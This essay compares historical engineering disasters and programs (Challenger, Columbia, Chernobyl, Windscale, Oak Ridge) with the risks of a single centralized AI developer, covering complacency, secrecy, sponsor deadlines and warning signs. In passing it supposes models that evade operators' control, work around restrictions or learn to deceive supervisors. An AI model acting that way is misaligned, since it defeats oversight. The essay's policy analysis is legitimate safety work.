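Under the proposed test, this counts as normalization, but it differs from the process Vaughan described. NASA's managers had come to believe that the seals were safe, whereas Kaplan said that holding back alone would achieve little, without claiming that the danger had passed. A monopoly would remove that reason for loosening the rules, so the case supports advocates of a sole developer more than their critics. The test also could not be applied to a sole developer as it stands, because there would be no competitors' moves to compare.

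An episode at xAI looks more like the shuttle case. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models. NASA had likewise changed what counted as a failure after it had the results. Still, this is one decision by a company facing fierce competition, and a run of successes may have had nothing to do with it.

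Complacency would probably affect a sole AI developer too. People become complacent when they take a lack of disasters as proof of safety, and a monopoly gives them no reason to stop and removes some of the outsiders who might object. Whether this would lead to a disaster is much less certain, since the shuttle flew with damaged seals for years before an unusually cold morning led to one.

An inspector with access to the project's files could look for the drift directly by checking whether the developer set each limit before or after seeing the results it applied to, and how many anomalies it had fixed and how many it had explained and accepted. Relaxing a rule after a new experiment would be a sign of learning, but relaxing it after a few quiet months, or just before a date the sponsor cared about, would resemble what NASA was doing in 1985.

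## Would secrecy keep hazards from the people who need to know?

NASA's managers had the evidence about the damaged seals but misread it. Other programs went wrong because the people working next to a hazard didn't know about it, even though somebody else already did.

Secrecy can keep hazards from the people who need to know in three ways. Security rules can let each person learn only what their job requires. Leaders or sponsors can deliberately hide a fault. Or a fact can fail to reach the people who need it even though nobody has hidden it, which is called structural secrecy. NASA published a great deal about the shuttle and still suffered from structural secrecy. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who gave final approval for Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it. Declassifying documents would not have helped them, so it matters which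 of these problems an AI project would have.

### Green water at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the far more common uranium-238. The uranium-235 was for the bomb that physicists were designing at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Army's policy was to keep information held at Los Alamos from leaving the site. In an oral history from the Nuclear Museum, an engineer at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant recalls that he didn't really understand the overall picture and that people there never used the word "uranium."

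Feynman, who later sat on the Challenger commission, was then a young physicist at Los Alamos. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls that the Oak Ridge staff kept mismeasuring uranium-235, and his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting to find out why. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a uranium compound dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified the uranium. They said they would, unaware that it might be dangerous.

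The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms in Feynman's recollection, and knew that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. They did not know that a chain reaction needs far less uranium when it is dissolved in water. A chain reaction continues when the neutrons from each split atom go on to split at least one more, on average. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. Engineers now put the smallest amount that can sustain a reaction at about 0.8 kilogram in a water solution, compared with about 50 kilograms for a bare metal sphere. A chain reaction in a tank of solution could give everyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation, though the tank would not explode like a bomb.

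J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate the safe quantities, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found more hazards than Segrè had, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. The staff needed only to space the boxes out and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give these instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules without understanding how things worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain it. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

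Feynman told this story to amuse an audience some thirty years later, and he is its hero, so he may have embellished the details. But the physics is right, and the Army protected very little by withholding it, since physicists had published the effect of slow neutrons on uranium in 1939. Understanding the hazard did not prevent every accident at the plant, though. Everyone knew of it by June 1958, when uranium solution drained into a drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived.

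The same policy slowed the work at Los Alamos. The young men the Army had recruited to run calculating machines were told nothing about what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine in three months and invented better methods. Some of the improvement probably came from the change of supervisor, since Feynman's predecessor had been busy making a machine print tables nobody needed. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. Dividing knowledge limits what any one spy can take, but Fuchs's job gave him access to much of the design.

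### A rule without its reason

Chernobyl's operators also had a safety rule that nobody had properly explained to them. Their reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, but it absorbs fewer when it boils into steam, so the reaction can speed up and make still more steam. Control rods, which absorb neutrons strongly, hold this feedback in check, so it becomes much more dangerous when operators have pulled most of them out.

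On November 30, 1975, the first large RBMK reactor, at Leningrad, had an accident that released radioactivity. Its operators had been running it with too few control rods in the core. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by the agency's nuclear safety advisers that includes two Soviet inquiries, a government commission understood by 1976 that the design was at fault. The leading Soviet reactor institute wanted an additional, faster emergency shutdown system, but engineers did not install one until after Chernobyl. Nobody told the managers of the other RBMKs the real cause of the Leningrad accident.

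The operators did receive a limit. If the core held the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods, they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in NEI Magazine that staff there and at other plants thought the limit was for controlling how power was distributed across the core. He had good reason to shift the blame, since a Soviet court had sent him to prison. The IAEA's advisers reached the same conclusion about what the operators believed, although they had corresponded with him.

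Engineers discovered the flaw in the rods in late 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully raised, more than a meter of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced that water, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction near the bottom of the core briefly increased. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by raising the power, and the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

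The RBMK's chief designer told the other plants about the finding and said he would change the design. He also recommended that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the 211 rods. He did not make the changes, and the plants did not adopt the limit. People seem to have thought that the conditions for trouble would never occur, and, in the advisers' words, "apparently the matter was forgotten."

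On April 26, 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor had withdrawn nearly all the control rods during a test. The computer that calculated the effective number still inserted was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, so the operators probably did not know how far below the required minimum they were. The shutdown rods then went in, and a power surge destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers could not establish what began the surge, but thought the rods had probably contributed decisively. Engineers had already measured the rods' ability to raise power as they entered the core at two reactors, including this one. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the Chornobyl plant's history, dates the documentation of this effect to December 1983.

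Most of this was structural secrecy, since the designer did send out the warning but nobody who received it understood how much it mattered. The silence about Leningrad is harder to classify. That plant belonged to the ministry that made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and Chernobyl to the ministry of energy, so official secrecy and ordinary bureaucratic distance would have had much the same effect. Better-informed operators might still have continued. The operators broke a rule they did know, and changed the test when the reactor did not reach the planned power. But a crew is more likely to break a limit it thinks is for keeping the power even than one it knows the emergency shutdown depends on.

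### What outsiders worked out for themselves

Deliberate concealment came after the accident. The Soviet government had not announced it when monitors in Sweden picked up the fallout. In August 1986 Soviet experts described the accident to an IAEA meeting in Vienna, blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the control rods. The agency's advisers found the account plausible and largely repeated it. The British government had also withheld information about a nuclear accident, in its case the full inquiry report on the Windscale fire.

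The omission did not last long. The Soviet delegation had released data on the reactor's last minutes, and analysts in other countries tried to simulate the power surge. Some could not reproduce it from the causes the delegation had given, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987, and in 1992 the advisers shifted much of the blame from the operators to the design.

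Partial data was enough to expose what the delegation had left out, which is encouraging for anyone who would have to oversee a secretive developer. But the analysts could do this only because their own countries had reactors, and therefore reactor physicists and simulation programs. A world monopoly on frontier AI would leave few outsiders with comparable expertise and tools.

### Why a sole developer would have to keep secrets

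A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole system, and the developer cannot get it back. That alone justifies a good deal of secrecy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. A national project would get that help by default.

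Forethought's analysis suggests that a single project would have fewer security systems for attackers to break into, and more money to protect them than any of several smaller projects would have. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner, before its defenses were ready. Some weak points increase with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. And a government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging them.

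Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal, but that more capable thieves would try to steal them. If so, a monopoly would do more to keep the weights from criminals and minor states than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. Forethought offers this as a rough judgment, but it is reasonable, and it weakens a main argument for centralizing. The project would have the drawbacks of secrecy and might still lose the weights to China, the adversary its supporters worry about most.

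The harms of secrecy begin inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the technical teams working directly with a model will be the first to know about a new danger. That may be well before release, because a model can do harm while it is still in training or while only the developer's staff are using it. Someone could steal or misuse it, or it could evade its operators' control or speed up AI research so much that people could no longer follow what was happening. Outsiders might not know that the model existed, which is already true to some extent. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The government has rejected or pulled back several of them without explaining why.

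Many of the staff of an AI project would be the world's experts on the hazard, unlike the Oak Ridge workers, but they would not know about each other's work. Suppose one team sees a model work around a restriction and treats it as a curiosity. If two other teams have seen the same thing that month and security rules stop the teams from discussing it, nobody knows there is a pattern.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, and also whenever they increase the effective computing power behind a model by a set amount or a model shows an ability on a fixed list. Urgent warnings would have their own channel, modeled on the CRITIC system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one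 hour. So a secret organization can move a warning quickly if it has prepared to do so. But a fast channel would have done little about the RBMK's rods, because the people who had the information did not think it was urgent.

### The case for publishing the research

*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, proposes almost the opposite of a secret monopoly. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Developers delay it until 2040 and make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments can then see what everyone is doing and enforce limits on it. The plan is meant to replace a world in which companies are "racing each other in secrecy" and a very small group could control the only superintelligent systems.

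Judged by the Soviet case, the plan has two advantages over a closed project. Many people outside any one developer would understand the technology well enough to notice a missing explanation. Other teams would also learn of a flaw that one team found, without relying on a chief designer to follow it up. People might still ignore a published flaw, as staff at the RBMK plants ignored the designer's warning, but publication would greatly increase the number of people who might act on it.

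But publishing research also lets everyone learn how to build the systems. Larsen and colleagues accept this because their international deal would control how fast anyone could use the knowledge. Without the deal, a developer that published everything would give up its lead and get no restraint in return, so a national AI project facing a foreign rival could not adopt their openness by itself. An international monopoly, with no rival, could come much closer. It would withhold its methods mainly to keep them from criminals and from countries tempted to start a secret project. Larsen and colleagues recommend Plan A but do not expect it to happen.

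### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Developers and the American government recently handled a hazard that they thought was too dangerous to describe. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that is designed to withstand quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses.

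According to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, and the administration had asked the companies to pause the work. One fear was that China might steal it. So governments and developers knew months before the public did. Outsiders cannot judge whether that delay was reasonable, because the answer depends on dates that the companies are withholding. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but no single company can replace cryptography that the whole internet uses.

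The basic approach was sound, because the people who run banks and networks need to know what to install and by when, and they can act on that without knowing how the attack works. The execution was worse. On December 2 the NSA called for an immediate upgrade of the most sensitive government systems, while a joint statement the same day said there was no immediate, widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

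The day before the companies' announcement, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that the public had only scattered clues to work from. He writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the experts who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. Outsiders had to guess, and one cryptographer inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the problem might lie in a widely used family of elliptic curves. If he was right, secrecy kept less from capable attackers than from ordinary network managers deciding what to replace first. Soghoian also warns that a rushed upgrade can bring down important systems.

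The case would have gone differently with a sole developer. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which was strong evidence that a foreign laboratory could find them too and that keeping them secret would be unsafe. A single project would have no such evidence, and a government that owned it might be tempted to keep a weakness secret for use in spying. Soghoian argues that the American process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws already favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and may ask to see findings first. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work.

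### What a closed project could still tell people

The precedents for secrecy apply more strongly to a sole AI project than the precedents for complacency do. A well-run project might avoid complacency, which develops over time, but it would need secrecy from the first day to protect its weights. Because the project would be a monopoly, most of the people able to judge the hazard would work inside it and be bound by the same secrecy. The harm would depend on whether the project also withheld information from its own staff. The US Navy kept its reactor designs from the public but taught reactor physics to the sailors who ran the reactors.

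Much of what people need for safety would be of little use to a thief.

| Information | Who needs it | What a thief or rival would gain | A reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Inspectors | The whole system | Let inspectors test the model on the project's own computers |
| Training methods | Reviewers checking a claim about safety | Help in building a competing system | Show them to cleared reviewers, and publish only under a deal like Plan A |
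| A working attack, such as a way to break a code | Whoever has to repair the weakness | A usable weapon | Publish the remedy and a deadline, and withhold the method |
| What a model can do | Governments and anyone planning defenses | An idea of how far ahead the project is | Publish the level of ability, with sensitive details left out |
| Accidents and unexplained behavior | Every team in the project, regulators and outside researchers | Usually little | Report within days inside the project, then publish |
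| The reason for a safety rule | Everyone who has to follow the rule | Usually little | Teach it along with the rule |

Publishing what a model can do is the hardest of these policies to accept, because news of a large lead might push a rival government to rush its own AI development or to attack. A project could reduce that risk by telling other governments privately first, as the companies did with the US government.

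The cryptography warning was also an easy case in that the public could install a remedy without examining the models. If the hazard were the model itself, for example because it had learned to deceive its supervisors, outsiders who received only an announcement would have to take the developer's word for both the problem and the repair. Independent reviewers with security clearance would then have to examine the system directly. They would become harder to find the longer the monopoly lasted, since nearly everyone qualified would soon have worked for the project.

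## Who would hurry a developer that has no rivals?

A developer with no rivals should have plenty of time to let reviewers examine its system. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." But state programs were usually under time pressure, because the politicians who paid for them wanted results by particular dates.

A sponsor's date can affect an engineering decision even if nobody tells an engineer to cut corners. The sponsor announces a date that usually looks achievable, but small problems use up the spare days until any further delay would mean missing it. Then someone reports a hazard. If managers class it as serious, the rules require them to resolve it before going on, which will make them late, whereas work can continue if they class it as routine. The evidence is usually ambiguous enough that they can call it routine in good conscience.

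### Hydrogen-bomb material from Windscale

Britain built two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale to make plutonium for atomic bombs. Each was a block of graphite with horizontal channels that held uranium fuel in finned aluminum cans. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the heated air went up a 400-foot chimney.

In July 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb too, and the program needed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing limits on nuclear tests that might take effect in 1958, so Britain was in a hurry to test its bomb and had no time to build another reactor. Managers instead loaded Pile 1 with enriched uranium and with an alloy of lithium and magnesium, because neutrons turn lithium into tritium. These materials burned easily. Staff warned about the danger, but their superiors dismissed the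 warnings.

Britain's first test of a hydrogen bomb, in May 1957, fell well short of its planned power, and the program then demanded about five times as much tritium. To get more out of the same pile, managers trimmed the cooling fins so that the fuel ran hotter, and packed more material into each can. Technical staff objected again. The first production run went well, which managers took as proof that the heat was not a problem. But the changes had created new hot spots, and the thermometers were still in their original positions. Daxue Sun writes that Windscale delivered its tritium on a very tight schedule, and credits the staff with working tirelessly to adapt the site.

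Neutrons also knock atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as a burst of heat. Operators released this energy from time to time by gently warming the pile. They began one release on October 7, 1957, thought it was dying out too early, and heated the pile again the next day. On October 10 they found fuel burning inside. Carbon dioxide failed to put the fire out, so the next day they used water, knowing the water might cause an explosion, and it worked.

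The official inquiry mainly blamed the second heating. It concluded that a burst uranium can had probably started the fire but could not rule out the lithium and magnesium, so it is unclear exactly how much the rush for tritium contributed. The rush certainly left the operators with a hotter, more flammable pile and instruments that missed its hottest parts.

The accident would have been much worse without a safety measure that had delayed construction. While the site was being built, a physicist named Terence Price warned that a burst can might catch fire and send radioactive dust up the chimney. People at a meeting dismissed the problem as too difficult and left it out of the minutes. Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research laboratory, was alarmed enough to order filters for the partly built chimneys. Because of the cost and lost time, people called the filters Cockcroft's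 Folly. By the usual estimate, they caught about 95% of the dust. Even with the filters, calculations suggest about 100 eventual cancer deaths, though population studies have not found an increase.

### What Macmillan told Parliament

The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, appointed the inquiry into its own accident with Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's approval (Hansard, 1957). The chairman, Sir William Penney, directed the weapons laboratory for which Windscale had been making tritium. The other members either worked for the authority or advised it. The committee interviewed 37 people in nine days, according to a summary of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

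Macmillan kept the full report secret because he feared it would harm his effort to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. On November 8 he gave Parliament what he called a "less technical version." He said that the fire had started during routine maintenance and had no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations Britain was building, which one member hoped the country could export. His statement did not mention tritium. Hansard records that when another member asked for an independent committee in any future accident, Macmillan replied that one difficulty was that "all the people who really are the experts in this" worked under the authority in one way or another. Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb the same day, and the United States agreed to renew cooperation the following summer, so the sponsor could consider the hurry a success.

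EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* notes that Macmillan kept the report secret for decades. The government opened most of its Windscale papers in January 1988 but held back a limited number (Hansard, 1988). Later that month, an energy minister told Parliament that everything in the release about the fire's causes and effects was already public (Hansard). He may have been right, but a great deal had come out in thirty years, so his answer is weak evidence of what the public could have known in 1957.

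### Columbia and February 19, 2004

By 2002 NASA was hurrying to finish part of the International Space Station, though it was not racing anyone. The station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put it on probation. NASA hoped to regain their confidence by completing the station's American core. That required launching a connecting module called Node 2, which a 2001 plan scheduled for February 19, 2004. Sean O'Keefe, who had proposed the recovery plan while working at the White House budget office, took over NASA to carry it out.

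The date was realistic at first, and managers assumed they could move it if they had a good reason. But the station's parts had to go up in a fixed order, so a delay to one flight delayed those behind it. Technical problems grounded the whole fleet in the summer of 2002. By the end of that year, NASA was cutting back tests, planning to work through the holidays and hiring a third shift. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. In December the program managers showed O'Keefe a slide that gave March 19 to April 19 as the most probable launch period for Node 2 but kept February 19 as the target.

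Meanwhile, a hazard could have stopped the flights. Insulating foam sometimes broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch, although the design rules forbade it. On October 7, 2002, a piece about a foot long came off a ramp near the front of the tank and damaged one of the boosters. Whenever NASA had noticed foam missing from that ramp before, it had recorded an "in-flight anomaly," which engineers had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. Its photo analysts recommended recording one again. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, due after the next launch, and later moved the due date past Columbia's flight as well. Holding the next shuttle into December would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit and delayed Node 2.

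Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the same ramp hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which earlier engineers had checked against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the protective tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the program usually overestimated damage, but they still wanted to see the wing.

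They asked three times for pictures from military telescopes or satellites. The head of the photo analysts asked on January 17, and a contractor's manager asked on January 21 on behalf of his staff. Later that day Rodney Rocha, the NASA co-chair of the team assessing the damage, emailed his superiors to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. By the morning of January 22, two managers had persuaded the Defense Department to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked senior colleagues whether any had a "requirement" for the images. They said no, and she did not ask the damage team. NASA withdrew the request 90 minutes after making it.

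Rocha's team took this as a refusal and debated whether it had a "mandatory need" for pictures. It could hardly prove that need without the pictures themselves. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he didn't want to bypass his managers. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

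Ham believed that nobody could repair the wing in orbit, and she worried about the time it would take to turn the shuttle for a photograph. Most of her questions about the foam concerned the next flight, because a serious finding would delay it and perhaps Node 2. She reread the reasoning for flying after October's foam loss and told her boss it "was lousy then and still is." The accident investigation board later outlined a rescue by another shuttle that might have saved the crew if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

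### How much did the date matter?

*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager had denied there was schedule pressure and every worker had reported a lot of it. The board believed the workers, but wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. In a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board called NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

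That caution seems right. The February 19 date helps explain why, in October 2002, managers gave a foam loss from that ramp a less serious label than any earlier loss they had noticed there, and why they let two more flights go ahead without an answer. But it cannot explain why they thought foam was harmless, because NASA had tolerated foam damage for two decades before anyone chose the date.

Windscale had a deadline because Britain wanted to test its bomb before a possible ban and to win back an ally, and NASA had one because it needed to satisfy budget officials. Neither deadline came from a competitor about to overtake the program. A sole AI developer could have a sponsor with similar concerns and, like NASA, would want to keep its funding. Launch pressure had also played some part in the loss of Challenger, and seventeen years later NASA was again letting its schedule influence how it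 handled a known fault.

### Would a longer lead make it easier to pause?

A national AI monopoly would probably face a foreign rival as well. American officials already describe AI as a race with foreign rivals. Gibbons notes that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the current race "Manhattan Project 2."

The argument for centralizing anyway is that going faster now would give the project a longer lead, which it could use to slow down later. If pooling the West's computing power lengthened an American lead from six months to a year, the project could stop for most of that year and still finish first. Forethought thinks the best time to stop would be after AI reaches human-level ability but before it far exceeds that level, when safety work would be especially valuable.

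The lead might not grow, though. Besides pooling its own resources, China could try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. Even if the lead grew, pausing a project meant to beat China would still be politically difficult, according to Forethought.

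NASA's experience supports that last point. Its managers had the authority to delay Node 2 and at first assumed they would get permission if they needed it, but they became reluctant to ask once their sponsors were judging them by whether they met the date. A longer lead would leave time for a pause, but the officials ordering it would still have to defend it in public. This would be easier if they had said at the start that the project exists partly so that it can stop, and had named the test results that would lead them to stop it. A government that instead presents the project as a race will have trouble explaining a pause.

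### Races that were not there

A lead is also of little use to a sponsor who doesn't know about it. The United States twice hurried to build weapons because it wrongly believed a rival was ahead or about to pull ahead.

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt approved a major program in October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a major program of its own because it expected a bomb to take years and needed the labor and materials for the war. Most American spending came after that decision. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission in Europe found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work at Los Alamos continued. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have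 left for reasons of conscience. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder at speeding up than after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan was still a reason to continue, but the fear of a German bomb that had persuaded Szilard no longer applied.

The second scare came in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. A panel advising President Eisenhower warned of a "missile gap," and intelligence estimates predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles able to reach the United States by about 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later recalled that he didn't join its generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake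 by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles.

These cases do not show that a race with China over AI would be imaginary. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years after the Soviets actually tested one, in August 1949. Roosevelt's advisers could not safely have assumed that Germany would not try to build one. But fear of a rival started both programs, and neither stopped when the fear turned out to be unfounded.

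Such a mistake about AI could take even longer to correct. Satellites can photograph data centers, as they did missile sites, but they can't show what the computers inside are training. The people best qualified to judge a rival's progress would probably work for the sole developer, whose budget would depend on their answer. In the 1950s the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and the Army and Navy disputed them. A government with a single AI project would need a separate group of experts to challenge the project's estimates.

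### Shareholders, one government or several

The pressure on a sole developer would depend on who was paying for it.

| Form | Sponsor | Likely reasons to hurry | Who could grant a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Shareholders and lenders | Debt on data centers, promised revenue, fear that the state will end its monopoly | Its executives and directors, within days |
| National program | One government | Elections, budget votes, military demands, a foreign rival | The head of government, possibly in secret |
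| International body | Several governments | Promises between members, threats to leave, a rival outside the group | Members, by a vote |

Hicks's quiet life is most plausible for the company, since customers would have nowhere else to go. But investors who had paid for huge data centers based on a forecast would want the revenue on time. If the company's directors wanted to delay a release, they would still have the advantage of not needing a vote in a legislature.

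A national program would most resemble Windscale. The government would want the product, employ the people making it and decide what the public learned if something went wrong. It could tolerate a delay more easily than shareholders could, because it would not need the project to make money. But its willingness to do so might depend on how close the next election was.

A group of governments would probably be the most patient sponsor for decisions that needed wide agreement. Under MacAskill's voting rules, no single member could insist on releasing a model by a certain date. But the rules leave ordinary decisions to the United States, and if those included the training timetable, an American election could still hurry the work. Partners can also add to the pressure. On the space station, the European and Japanese laboratories were due to be attached to Node 2, which was built in Italy, so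 a NASA delay would have delayed those partners too.

### How an AI sponsor would be different

Congress earned nothing from a shuttle flight, and Britain could use Windscale's tritium only after its weapons laboratory had built a bomb with it. An AI developer's sponsor, however, could use a model to write software or analyze intelligence as soon as training ended, or sell it to the public. Every month of testing would therefore delay benefits the sponsor could measure. An agency that wanted the model badly enough might ask for access before the tests were finished. But a sponsor that relied on the model every day would also suffer from its faults, and might learn to value the testing.

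AI development also has no deadline equivalent to February 19, 2004. A developer can give a model to a few users first, or hold it for an extra week, without disrupting ten other launches, so its managers should less often have to choose between reporting a hazard and missing a date that everyone knows. Sponsors can still create such a date, for instance by promising a new system at a summit. A sponsor's constant impatience may also be harder to detect than a deadline. Investigators could compare NASA's decisions about the foam with the calendar, but they would have more trouble showing that an AI developer cut its tests short because its sponsor always wanted the next model.

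The biggest difference is that an AI developer might stop needing its sponsor. Every program in the earlier comparison depended on a government for money. The Manhattan Project came closest to being an exception. Its leaders hid its budget from almost all of Congress, and in 1943 the secretary of war persuaded Senator Harry Truman to drop an inquiry into it. But it could not have continued without the president's support. A company whose AI could do most paid work might earn more than any investor could offer. A national project might become so useful to the president that Congress could no longer restrain the project or the president. Both the company and the national project would also need fewer employees, leaving fewer people who could refuse an order or report a problem.

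Forethought points out that rules limiting a single project would be set by policy, and so would be easier to abandon than limits imposed by competition. It asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and knows of no plan that comes close to being strong enough.

A sponsor can threaten to withhold money either to hurry a project or to stop a dangerous one. A developer that no longer needed the money could test a model for as long as it liked, as advocates of a monopoly hope. It could also skip the tests, and its former sponsor could do little about it. Sponsors would therefore have to secure another form of control while the developer still depended on them. The shared kill switches in MacAskill's plan are one attempt to do this.

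## Would a dangerous AI system give a warning, as failing hardware can?

A kill switch is useful only if people know when to use it. In the nuclear and spaceflight programs, measurable physical signs of trouble often appeared before a disaster. Engineers call such signs precursors. Anyone overseeing a sole AI developer would also want precursors, preferably ones that appear early enough to stop the project.

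### Counting neutrons in Chicago

Enrico Fermi had an almost perfect precursor in late 1942, when his team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Suppose that each neutron in such a pile leads, on average, to *k* more. While *k* is below 1, every chain of neutrons dies out, and one neutron from outside produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

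That comes to 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1, the reaction sustains itself. As the pile grew, the team counted neutrons and plotted the inverse of the count against the number of layers. The inverse falls toward zero as *k* approaches 1, so they could extend the curve to predict which layer would be enough. They laid the 57th layer on the night of December 1, with the control rods locked in place, and started the reactor the next afternoon.

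The neutron count had four useful properties. Anyone with the right instrument could take it. It rose as the pile got closer to danger, and rose faster the closer the pile got. The pile stayed where it was, so the team could recheck a doubtful reading. And the neutrons behaved the same whether or not anyone was counting them.

Most precursors give poorer warning than this. Ships recovered the shuttle's spent boosters from the ocean, so engineers could measure O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch, but the damage appeared on some flights and not others. NASA never recovered an external tank, so it had to study the missing foam in photographs.

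Some hardware also fails without any sign that people know to look for. In 1954, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air because of metal fatigue in the cabin. Investigators could at least reproduce the failure on the ground. They put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin burst from the same kind of fatigue after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

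### The alarm at Forsmark

A fifth property is that the warning reaches outsiders whether or not the operator wants it to. A few precursors have this property, as do many early signs of an accident already under way.

On the morning of April 28, 1986, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm, although he had not been near the reactor. Soon colleagues coming in from outside were setting it off too, because they had radioactive dust on their shoes. Managers thought the plant was leaking and evacuated most of the staff. But the dust's mix of radioactive elements did not match a leak at Forsmark, other Swedish stations were also finding it, and the wind had been blowing from the southeast. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow whether there had been an accident, and officials said they knew of none. That evening the Soviet government announced an accident at Chernobyl,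 about 1,100 kilometers from Forsmark.

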